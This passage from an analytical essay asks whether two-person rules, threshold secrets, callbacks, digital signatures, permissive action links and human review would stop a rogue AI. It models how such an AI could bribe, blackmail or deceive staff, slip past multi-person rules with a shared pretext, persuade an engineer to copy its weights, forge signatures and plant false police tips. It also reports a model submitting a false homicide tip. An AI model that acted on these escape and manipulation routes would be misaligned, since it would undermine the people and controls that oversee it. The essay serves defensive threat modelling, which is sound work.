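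Employees need to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to act the same day. Employers can also change what people gain or lose by reporting. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses the idea that a conspiracy is likely to break down when its members lose little and gain something by leaving, and notes that threats from enforcers can prevent this. Rewards for reporting, and leniency for those who have already taken a first payment, would make leaving more attractive. Protection for employees' families would make threats less effective.

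A rogue AI that can read the company's email may see a report before the security team does, so staff need a way to report in person or by phone. A rogue AI may also approach one person at each of 50 plants. Each plant would then have at most one report of what looks like an ordinary bribe, and only someone who received the reports from all the plants could see that they were connected.

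## Requiring more than one person

Employees can report only the approaches they recognize and are willing to mention. Requiring a second operator to approve any unusual chlorine dose would help even when the first has been bribed or deceived, because the attacker would have to bribe or deceive the second too. According to Premise 4, rules like this, and rules that make staff verify orders, would not stop a rogue AI.

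### The missile launch crew

The best-known two-person rule governs American nuclear missiles. Two officers staff each underground control center for the Minuteman missile. According to the National Park Service, a launch at one center, Delta One in South Dakota, would have begun with an alarm and a coded order over the speaker. After confirming that the order was genuine, the officers would have unlocked a safe and taken out two launch keys.

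Several physical safeguards prevent either officer from acting alone. To confirm an order, the officers compare its code with a sealed one. The U.S. Air Force's *MAF life* shows the safe for these codes at a center in Montana in 2015. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. The switches for the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both at once, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. An officer who shot the other therefore still could not launch. The officers did carry guns, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* says they had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorized launch. A crew in another control center also has to turn its own two keys, so an attacker would need four officers in two places.

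The same rule covers much of the other work on nuclear weapons. It is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act," according to *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, as quoted in The President and the Bomb. The U.S. Air Force requires both people to know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. By that standard, someone who signs off on an AI's design without understanding it doesn't count as a second person.

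The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon, and an attacker could try to fake such an emergency. The rule also doesn't protect against a bad launch order from the president, who can give one alone. The crews check only that the order is genuine.

### Dividing jobs and secrets

Separation of duties applies the idea to a whole process. If one employee requests a payment, another approves it and a third checks the accounts, nobody can both steal money and hide the theft. Smirnov could steal uranium from Luch partly because he both weighed it out and kept the records. At the water plant, the person who sets the chlorine dose shouldn't be the only one who tests the water.

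A threshold scheme divides a secret, such as a cryptographic key, so that any *k* of *n* holders must act together to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It relies on the fact that determining a straight line takes two points.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It keeps only the remainder after dividing each value by 13, so 15 becomes 2. The first person gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 11. The second gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 2, and the third gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 6. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which nobody gets.

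If the first two people combine their shares, they can calculate that the line changes by 2 − 11 = −9 in one step, which is the same as 4 when numbers wrap around after 12. Subtracting 4 from 11 gives the secret, 7. The first person alone knows only that the line has the value 11 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 12, exactly one slope would give that value, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three people, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large primes instead of 13.

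A single share doesn't contain enough information to recover the secret, however intelligent the attacker is, so a rogue AI would have to get a second share from whoever holds it. But when the holders combine their shares on a computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the secret. Some newer schemes avoid this by letting the holders jointly approve an action without ever combining their shares.

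The choice of *k* and *n* also matters. Suppose an attacker approaches every holder, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving in and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when the owners need the key. Suppose too that all of these events are independent.

| Holders needed | Attacker gets enough holders | Owners can't reach enough holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
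| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Letting any two of five keyholders approve an action is convenient, but it gives an attacker ten possible pairs and is nearly as weak as relying on a single keyholder. An organization that adds spare keyholders can therefore lose most of the benefit of a two-person rule while still appearing to have one.

### The arithmetic of persuading several people

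Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels," a term from computer security for ways around a protocol. They recommend making an already uncertain and risky attack harder with shared secrets and rules that require several people to authorize an action. If each of two people has a 1 in 10 chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both give in is 1 in 100. With three people, it is 1 in 1,000.

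Requiring a second person also raises the AI's risk of detection relative to its chance of success. Suppose each person gives in 10 percent of the time and reports the approach 30 percent of the time, and the AI tries the second person only after the first has agreed. Against one keyholder, it succeeds 10 percent of the time and someone reports it 30 percent of the time, or three reports for each success. Against two, it succeeds 1 percent of the time and someone reports it 33 percent of the time, or 33 reports for each success.

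All of this depends on the safeguards failing independently. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's similar calculation for a car's brakes. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in 100, provided that a fault in one doesn't affect the other. When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

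A shared reason could be a forged notice about weak chlorine that both of the plant's operators read. Suppose such a pretext convinces everyone at once with probability *s*, and otherwise each person gives in independently with probability *p*. Then the probability that all *n* people give in is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.1.

| People required | No shared pretext | Shared pretext works 5% of the time | Shared pretext works 1% of the time |
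|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

If the shared pretext works on everyone 5 percent of the time (*s*), adding a second person more than halves the risk, but adding a third lowers it only from 6.0 to 5.1 percent. Adding more people can never bring it below 5 percent. Lowering *s* to 1 percent helps a two-person team far more than adding a third member.

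To do that, the plant could give the two operators different information. One might read the supplier's notice while the other measures the strength of the chlorine in the tank. They could also answer to different superiors, so that a forged instruction in one manager's name wouldn't bind both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that checks on consequential actions may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. It recommends stronger authorization with fewer shared weaknesses as the possible harm increases, and says reviewers need enough information and a practical ability to refuse. A junior operator who would lose their job for delaying the shift supervisor may not have that ability.

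The AI can also undermine the operators' independence by having the first one it recruits vouch for the plan to the second. If each operator alone has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and a trusted colleague's word raises the second operator's chance to 50 percent, the chance of recruiting both rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Choosing the second operator at random from another team, shortly before the action, would make this harder.

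### Cases where several people failed together

The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to work together to open its vault. In 2004, thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced the managers to help. Bunn and Sagan report that the thieves got away with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, alleging that he had taken part willingly and that his family's kidnapping was a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

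The robbery is strong evidence that a two-person rule can fail against an organized attacker. The rule still made the robbery harder, because the gang had to identify both managers and hold two families at the same time. But each manager was very likely to obey. If a threat to someone's family works 90 percent of the time, it works on two people 81 percent of the time even if their decisions are independent. Bunn and Sagan cite an earlier study of major crimes that found that such coercion often succeeded.

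Extra keyholders are therefore a weak defense against kidnapping unless the attackers can't tell whom to kidnap. If the bank had drawn two managers at random from 20 each morning, a gang holding two managers' families overnight would have had a 1 in 190 chance of having the right pair. A rogue AI without accomplices would have to find a damaging secret about each keyholder to blackmail them both.

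A shared cause can have the same effect as a shared threat. In October 1984, two Sikh bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, after she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. One was a longtime guard and a personal favorite, and the other had joined recently. The officer in charge of her security said the security team had planned for an attack from outside. Neither guard stopped the other, because both were in the plot.

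Bunn and Sagan report that several insiders working together committed about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts in most countries with weapons-usable material, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

The 10 percent figure gives a rough idea of how far insiders are from being independent. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is willing to steal. If willingness were independent, requiring a second keyholder would cut thefts a thousandfold, because only one in 1,000 would-be thieves would have a willing partner. If one in ten had a willing partner, as one might infer from the database, the requirement would cut thefts only tenfold. The true benefit could be smaller, because many of the lone thieves in the database didn't need a partner and never looked for one. It could also be larger,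 because recruiting a particular keyholder is harder than recruiting anyone in the building who is willing.

Deception is probably the easiest way for an AI to get past several people at once. A second approver on the Arup video call would have seen the same fake colleagues. In 2025, several people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit unknowingly approved a theft because their screens all showed the same false transaction.

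### Whether extra people can make a site less safe

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned against the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways in which adding people can make security worse.

Sagan called the first common-mode error, another name for a common-cause failure, and illustrated it with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, he assumes that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines too. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all power is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three. Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

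The human equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who is working for the attackers. This argument applies better to guards than to keyholders, because a new guard gets a weapon and access to the site and may be able to do great harm alone. A new keyholder whose consent is required in addition to everyone else's can't open anything alone. The danger returns if the new keyholder can substitute for an existing one, as in the two-of-five scheme.

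Sagan's second problem is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to be careful. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, though we can't know from a single case whether fewer reviewers would have found it.

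The third problem is overconfidence, or what Sagan calls overcompensation. People who feel safer take bigger risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might stiffen a rubber seal. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of a second seal behind it, but the cold impaired both. Similarly, an operator might approve a doubtful dose of chlorine because a colleague will check it, and the colleague might approve it because the operator already has.

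Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these problems are real but that nobody had measured their strength. In Sagan's shirking model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the results change if each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

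| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards occurs because Sagan subtracts. Bunn considers multiplying more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces. The second row, which matters most for a two-person rule, shows that two people do better than one even with Sagan's assumptions. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the value of a third or fourth approver, but not to do without a second. Bunn also points out that a site needs enough staff to have a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

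A later computer simulation partly supported Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) modeled a government that keeps hiring guards until the public feels safe. Security first improved and then declined, because the number of guards outgrew the government's ability to supervise them and attackers could infiltrate the force more easily. Shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a decline. The simulation used assumed values, so it shows that Sagan's account is coherent, but not that real sites have reached the point of decline.

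Bunn proposed measuring the effects in mock attacks, but such tests need honest participants. Bunn and Sagan report that the guard contractor at the Y-12 weapons plant told its staff up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. Shirking by approvers should be easier to measure. A plant could occasionally submit requests that ought to be refused and record how often the second person approves them, as long as something else stops the dose from going through.

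Norman adds that dedicated workers who want to finish a job will defeat a safeguard that slows them down, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. Under a two-person rule, the equivalent is lending a colleague your password so they don't have to wake you at three in the morning. The colleague then has both passwords, and an attacker needs to deceive only one person. Sites can reduce the temptation by applying the rule only to the few actions that could do serious harm.

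### Where the rules apply

A two-person rule protects only the places that have one. This is a more serious difficulty for the RAND argument than the chance that an AI will persuade two people. An attacker that wants to threaten a whole population can choose among nuclear and chemical weapons, water supplies, power stations and much else, and it needs only some of them. If an AI had a 1 percent chance of getting past the two-person rule at each of 100 sites, and could try them all without anyone connecting the attempts, its chance of getting past at least one would be 63 percent. At the rates assumed earlier, it could also expect about 33 reports, so the risk depends heavily on whether anyone compares them.

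Introducing and testing such rules takes years, which defenders won't have if AI becomes dangerous quickly. A rule about existing keys also can't stop an AI from inventing a weapon those keys don't control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment may never exist. They claim only that well-designed safeguards could deny, delay and expose an attack, and the arithmetic supports that claim for a single well-run site.

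Model weights are among the most important things for AI companies to protect with such rules. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A rogue AI trying to escape its developer's control might therefore ask an employee to copy its weights.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable model in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 controls. But that month it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, a category that included people with continuing access to the systems that process the weights. If an AI persuaded an engineer with that access to help it, the engineer would fall into this category.

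Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so copying them out would take a long time, giving staff longer to notice. Like the small dosing pump at the water plant, this limit works even if the AI has persuaded both approvers, unless those two people can also raise the limit.

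## Verifying orders: separate channels and cryptographic authorization

A two-person rule offers little protection if both people believe the same forged order. Suppose the water plant's two operators get a message from the company's head of operations telling them to double the chlorine dose. They need to know whether the message came from her, whether she has the right to order the change, and whether someone has deceived her. Even a genuine order that she has the right to give can poison the town if she based it on a forged laboratory report.

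Most safeguards deal with only one or two of these problems.

| Safeguard | Did the order come from the named person? | Did they have the right to give it? | Had someone deceived them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Shows this, unless the attacker controls the line | No | Sometimes, if the call makes them think again |
| One-time shared code | Shows this, unless the code has leaked | No | No |
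| Digital signature | Shows this, unless someone has stolen the key or can forge it | Only with a list of who may sign what | No |
| Hardware login key | Shows who logged in | No | Protects only against false websites |
| Permissive action link on a nuclear weapon | Shows that someone supplied the right code | Only if nobody else can get the code | No |
| Checking the facts with another source | No | No | Often, if the source is independent |

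The last column is nearly empty because cryptography can tie an order to a person but can't show that the person's reasons for giving it are true. Somebody has to check the reasons separately, for instance by testing the water.

### How the checks work

Out-of-band verification can be as simple as calling the head of operations on the number in the staff directory. The operators shouldn't use a number from the message, because whoever forged the message would answer. An AI that can imitate her voice can easily call the plant, but to receive the plant's call it also has to divert her phone line or change the directory. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, but only after sending the money.

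A shared code lets operators verify a caller even when they can't recognize the voice. The two sides meet in advance, and each takes a copy of a printed list of random numbers. During a call, the operator asks for the number on, say, line 17, and both sides then cross it out so that an eavesdropper can't reuse it. With six-digit numbers, an impostor has a one in a million chance of guessing right. Missile crews confirm launch orders with sealed codes based on the same idea.

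A digital signature also protects the content of an order. The signer has a secret key, and everyone else has a matching public key that can check signatures but can't make them. A small example of RSA, one of the oldest methods, uses the number 33, which is 3 × 11. A computer first reduces the order to a short number, say 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 16, dividing by 33 and seeing that the remainder is 4 again. If an attacker changes the dose in the order, the short number will almost certainly change too, and the check will fail.

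The numbers 33 and 3 are public, and the 7 is secret. But anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7. They multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, then find a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are very hard to factor. A signed order also needs a date and a serial number, or an attacker could resend a genuine order from last year.

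A hardware login key is a small device that signs login requests. When an employee registers one with a website, it creates a separate key for that site's address. At each login, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address it is really connected to, and the device signs the result. On a fake page with a slightly different address, the device has no matching key, so it produces nothing the attacker can use on the real site. A fooled employee can't read the signature out to an attacker as they could a code from a text message. The device doesn't protect against an employee who wants to help the attacker, or against malicious software that takes over a session after login.

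### Nuclear weapons that need a code

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without a code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, when U.S. officials worried that a host country or a renegade general might use the weapons. Early versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones take a 12-digit code and disable the weapon after several wrong entries. Ten guesses at a random 12-digit code have a one in 100 billion chance of success.

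Callbacks and signatures work only if staff notice a failed check and refuse the order. A deceived, bribed or converted crew can ignore the check, but it can't arm a nuclear weapon locked by a permissive action link (PAL), because it doesn't have the code until its superiors send it. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system, so Ukraine couldn't readily use the weapons.

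A water company could do something similar by locking the dosing pump at a safe rate until headquarters sends a code for a particular dose on a particular day. A rogue AI that had recruited both operators would then also need a code. It could try to manipulate the people who issue codes, but there can be far fewer of them, and they can work somewhere else and see different information. A PAL can't correct a mistaken decision at the top, because if an AI convinced a president that an attack was under way, the president's order would come with genuine codes.

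### A payment from request to execution

Suppose the water company owes its chlorine supplier $2 million, and a clerk gets an email, apparently from the finance director, asking her to pay it today into a new bank account. The clerk enters the payment in the company's system as a request, which moves no money. She then calls the director on the number in the staff directory and reads out the amount and the account. If the email was forged, the director can tell her so before any money is sent.

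In this case, the director did send the email, because he had received a letter from the supplier about its new account. He may have been fooled by the letter, so a second employee calls the supplier on the number in the original contract. The supplier can confirm whether it sent the letter, which the clerk couldn't learn by calling the director. The payment system meanwhile compares the amount with the director's limit of $1 million and selects a second approver from another department.

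Each approver then reads the payee, the account number and the amount on a separate device with its own screen, and signs those details. The bank checks the signatures against the keys it has on file and rejects the payment if any detail differs from what the approvers signed. Because the account is new, the bank waits a day and notifies the company's treasurer before it sends the money.

The procedure takes perhaps an hour of staff time and a day of waiting, which is reasonable for a $2 million payment but excessive for a box of pens. It could still fail if someone at the supplier were involved in the fraud or if the attacker had diverted the supplier's phone line. But an attacker would need to get past people at three organizations, and each call creates a chance that someone will report the attempt.

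### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting authorized people to sign the transaction that moved it. The money was in a cold wallet, which is meant to be safer because its keys stay offline, and NCC Group reports that at least three people had to sign each transaction.

Bybit's staff prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. According to Sygnia's forensic investigation, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the attackers seem to have taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers. Hacken, a blockchain security firm, dates the code change to two days before the theft.

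The signers thought they were making a routine transfer to a wallet that Bybit used for daily business, and their screens showed that transfer. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said every signer had seen the correct address. But the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet they were transferring from. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

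The signatures were valid and came from Bybit signers who had the authority to move the money. But a signing device signs the data it receives, whatever the computer screen next to it shows. The signatures therefore proved that the signers had approved the data, but not that they knew what it would do. Extra signers who relied on the same page wouldn't have helped, because *s*, the chance that one deception works on everyone, was close to 1.

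An independent display can lower *s*. The signing device, or a second computer running another supplier's software, works out from the data itself what the transaction will do and shows the result before anyone signs. The attackers would then have to corrupt both displays in the same way. According to an account from the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited in Communications of the ACM, the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the code underneath did something else. A second display could reveal such a mismatch.

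The second display has to be readable, though. If it shows a long string of letters and digits, most people will approve the string and trust the screen that is easier to read. If each of three signers independently has a 30 percent chance of reading the second display carefully enough to notice a problem, the chance that at least one notices is 66 percent. That is much better than no check, but a 34 percent chance that all three miss the problem is too high when $1.5 billion is at stake.

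A limit on what the signers can approve would be more reliable. If the wallet had allowed only transfers to a short list of addresses, with a delay of several days for any other change, the attackers' transaction would have failed or been delayed even though everyone had signed it. Hacken likewise proposes automatic monitoring, alerts that a person verifies, and a lock that blocks a malicious transaction before it takes effect. Like the small dosing pump, such limits don't depend on anyone noticing the deception.

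The Bybit hack is good evidence for premise 4, that multi-person rules and verified orders wouldn't stop a rogue AI, when all the participants see the same information. It is weaker evidence when the rules include independent displays and limits. The attackers also didn't have to persuade anyone at Bybit of anything unusual. They waited for a routine transaction and changed what it did, so the signers had nothing suspicious to report.

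### Enrolment and lost keys

A signature can prove who sent an order only if somebody has recorded which key belongs to which person. An attacker who gets their own key recorded under the finance director's name can make valid signatures as the director. Callbacks have the same weakness, because an attacker who first persuades the personnel office to change the director's phone number on file will receive the call meant to verify the order.

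Lost keys are a bigger difficulty because staff have a legitimate reason to replace keys every day. At a company with 50,000 users, if 2 percent lose a key each year, the help desk will handle about 1,000 replacements, or four every working day. The attackers who got help desks to reset passwords could ask for a replacement key instead, and their request would only have to resemble one of these. If a help-desk worker approves it, the attacker can get past the login system, however strong it is otherwise.

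Companies can avoid many requests for replacement keys by giving each employee two keys at the start, one to keep at home. An employee who still needs a replacement can appear in person with identification, or a manager who knows them can call them back to confirm the request. The company can also notify the employee at every contact address already on file, wait a day before issuing the new key, and block it from approving large payments for the first week, so that the real employee has time to object.

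These measures are a nuisance, and applying them to 50,000 people would probably lead the help desk to take shortcuts. It makes more sense to keep the strictest ones for the few dozen people who can do serious damage. For them, replacing a key should require as many people as using it does. If two people must approve a dangerous dose but one help-desk worker can replace both of their keys, that worker alone is enough to get the dose approved.

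### Delay in an emergency

Attackers often invent emergencies because people skip checks when they are in a hurry. But some emergencies are real. If sewage gets into the water supply, operators may have to raise the chlorine dose before they can reach the head of operations.

Checking an urgent order is worthwhile when it prevents more harm, on average, than the delay causes. Suppose one urgent order in 1,000 is a forgery that would do $50 million of damage, and that checking always exposes it. Checking then prevents an average of $50,000 of damage per order, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. Delaying a payment by ten minutes costs next to nothing, but the same delay in treating contaminated water could make people ill. Forgeries should be more common among urgent orders than routine ones, because attackers deliberately make their forgeries urgent.

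The American military resisted PALs partly because it feared that a malfunction would disable weapons in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert and former missile officer, said that the Strategic Air Command set the codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried that codes would be unavailable, and that launch checklists included a step to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had made it nearly useless, for a reason they thought was responsible.

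Organizations can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance what staff may do without checking. The plant could let operators raise the dose immediately to the highest level that is safe to drink, and require a code for anything above it. Staff could also be allowed to stop a payment or shipment without verifying the request, since they can usually restart it later. This works less well where stopping is harmful. For example, an AI could forge an order to close the valves and cut off a town's water.

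A sound emergency procedure also needs a second channel that is staffed at all hours. If staff carry on without confirmation when that channel is down, an attacker can bypass the check by disabling the channel. For the most dangerous acts, staff should refuse the order if they can't reach anyone to confirm it.

### Whether the signatures themselves will hold

An AI that could forge signatures would not need to fool or recruit the person whose signature it forged. AI-assisted work in 2026 made this possibility more serious. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a key of that size is about as secure as a 74-bit key in symmetric encryption. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, broke Lu's record by using Claude to factor an 896-bit number into two 135-digit primes (Weis, 2026,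 *RSA-896*). According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the computation ran on idle graphics processors.

The next common key size above these is 1,024 bits, which old equipment may still accept. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and to factor them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

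Length matters so much because factoring a number takes rapidly more work as the number gets longer. By the usual formula for the fastest published method on ordinary computers, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. An attacker can overcome a factor of 30 by using more computers for longer, but would need a better method to overcome a factor of 35 billion.

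Researchers sometimes find better methods of attack. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique from September that forges signatures without factoring. It is practical only against 1,024-bit keys, but it also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Longer keys therefore provide a large margin against known attacks, but a new method could reduce that margin.

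Newer systems, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems chosen to resist future quantum computers, so progress in factoring doesn't carry over to them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The US government found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to a statement the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December.

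Neither statement identifies the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) cautions that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omission doesn't by itself mean that an algorithm is insecure, though he too finds the list slightly odd. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, but that cryptographers can use "broken" to mean that an attack is faster than expected, even if it is still impractical.

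Unreleased models helped to find these weaknesses, and the companies told the government. A rogue AI with the same ability could keep a discovery to itself and forge orders that pass every signature check. It could do this without approaching anyone who might report it. This is a reason to combine signatures with checks that don't depend on the same mathematics, such as a printed list of numbers, which an advance in factoring would not help an attacker guess.

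Organizations can also require two signatures based on different mathematical problems, so that a forger has to break both. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, encourages such combinations and recommends designing systems so that staff can quickly replace a scheme that fails. The group was assessing separate results, in which Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The group advises continuing the move to the new standards because, against them, this attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from feasible.

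Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Soghoian worries that a hurried change across the economy will cause outages. Such a change will also make deception easier for a while, because when every employee has to register a new key, a call from someone claiming to be from IT and offering to help will sound normal.

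### A false tip to the police

Callbacks and signatures work between people who already know each other. Police tip lines, courts and regulators also have to accept messages from strangers, and some promise anonymity to encourage people to come forward. They can't insist on knowing who sent a message, so they have to judge it by its content.

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam.

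Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police said it took two months to detect and report the tip, and called the delay unacceptable.

Nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a plan of its own, so the incident provides little evidence of what a rogue AI would attempt. It is more informative about how institutions handle a false message. Marking the tip as spam kept it from misleading an investigation, but didn't reveal that an AI had sent it. In the earlier model of recruitment, a report counted only if someone acted on it. Similarly, if false tips are marked as spam and nobody follows up, an AI can keep rewording them until one gets through.

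A rogue AI could use a false tip to send police to the home of an employee who was about to report a bribe, or to cast suspicion on the only operator who refused to help. Detectives should therefore look for independent evidence before acting on an anonymous accusation, as they generally try to do. Tip line staff could also keep rejected messages and check them for repeated wording or a common technical source. In Philadelphia, the sender's developer eventually came forward. A rogue AI running on rented or stolen computers would have no developer reviewing its activity, so the police would have to make the connection themselves.

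## Humans in the loop: a check or a way in

Most protected systems rely on a person to approve unusual requests. Governments and AI companies often present this arrangement, called having a human in the loop, as a safeguard. But the person could be the easiest part of the system for a persuasive AI to get past because, unlike software that checks signatures, people get tired and make friends.

Whether a person in the loop is a check or a way in depends largely on whether their consent is required in addition to the other checks or can override one of them. A missile officer can't launch without a valid order, so persuading the officer isn't enough. But a help-desk worker can reset the password of a caller who has failed to log in, so an attacker who persuades the worker no longer needs the original password.

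### Required consent and override

Suppose software and an operator both review every request to change the water plant's chlorine dose. The software approves 5 percent of harmful requests, the operator approves 40 percent, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a change, 2 percent of harmful requests get through (0.05 × 0.40). If either can approve it, 43 percent get through, because the plant stops only the 57 percent that both reject (0.95 × 0.60).

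The table also shows what happens if the AI can persuade the operator every time. The assumed pass rates for legitimate requests are 95 percent for the software and 90 percent for an unpersuaded operator.

| Who has to approve | Harmful requests that pass | Harmful requests that pass if the AI always persuades the operator | Legitimate requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 5% | 5% | 95% |
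| Operator only | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Both | 2% | 5% | 86% |
| Either | 43% | 100% | 99.5% |

If both the operator and the software have to approve a request, a perfectly persuasive AI still has to get past the software, so the plant is as safe as it would be with the software alone. If either can approve, the AI can bypass the software by persuading the operator. But organizations have a good reason to allow overrides, because a plant that can't raise its dose when sewage gets into the water is dangerous too. Requiring both approvals blocks about one legitimate request in seven, while accepting either blocks only one in 200.

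The mistakes probably aren't independent. The harmful requests that get past the software will tend to be the ones that look most normal, so the operator might pass 80 percent of those, and 4 percent of all harmful requests would get through both checks. Even if the operator passed everything the software passed (a complete common-cause failure), only 5 percent would get through.

The overconfidence that Sagan described can still make the plant less safe. If managers count on the reviewer and let the software pass 20 percent of harmful requests, 8 percent would get through both checks, which is more than the strict software alone would let through.

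Some systems act on their own unless a person stops them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes that person as "on the loop," whereas a weapon with a human "in the loop" can't engage a target until an operator authorizes it. Persuading someone on the loop doesn't release anything the software has blocked. But if that person is asleep, the system still acts, while one that requires consent would wait.

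### How well people review what AI systems do

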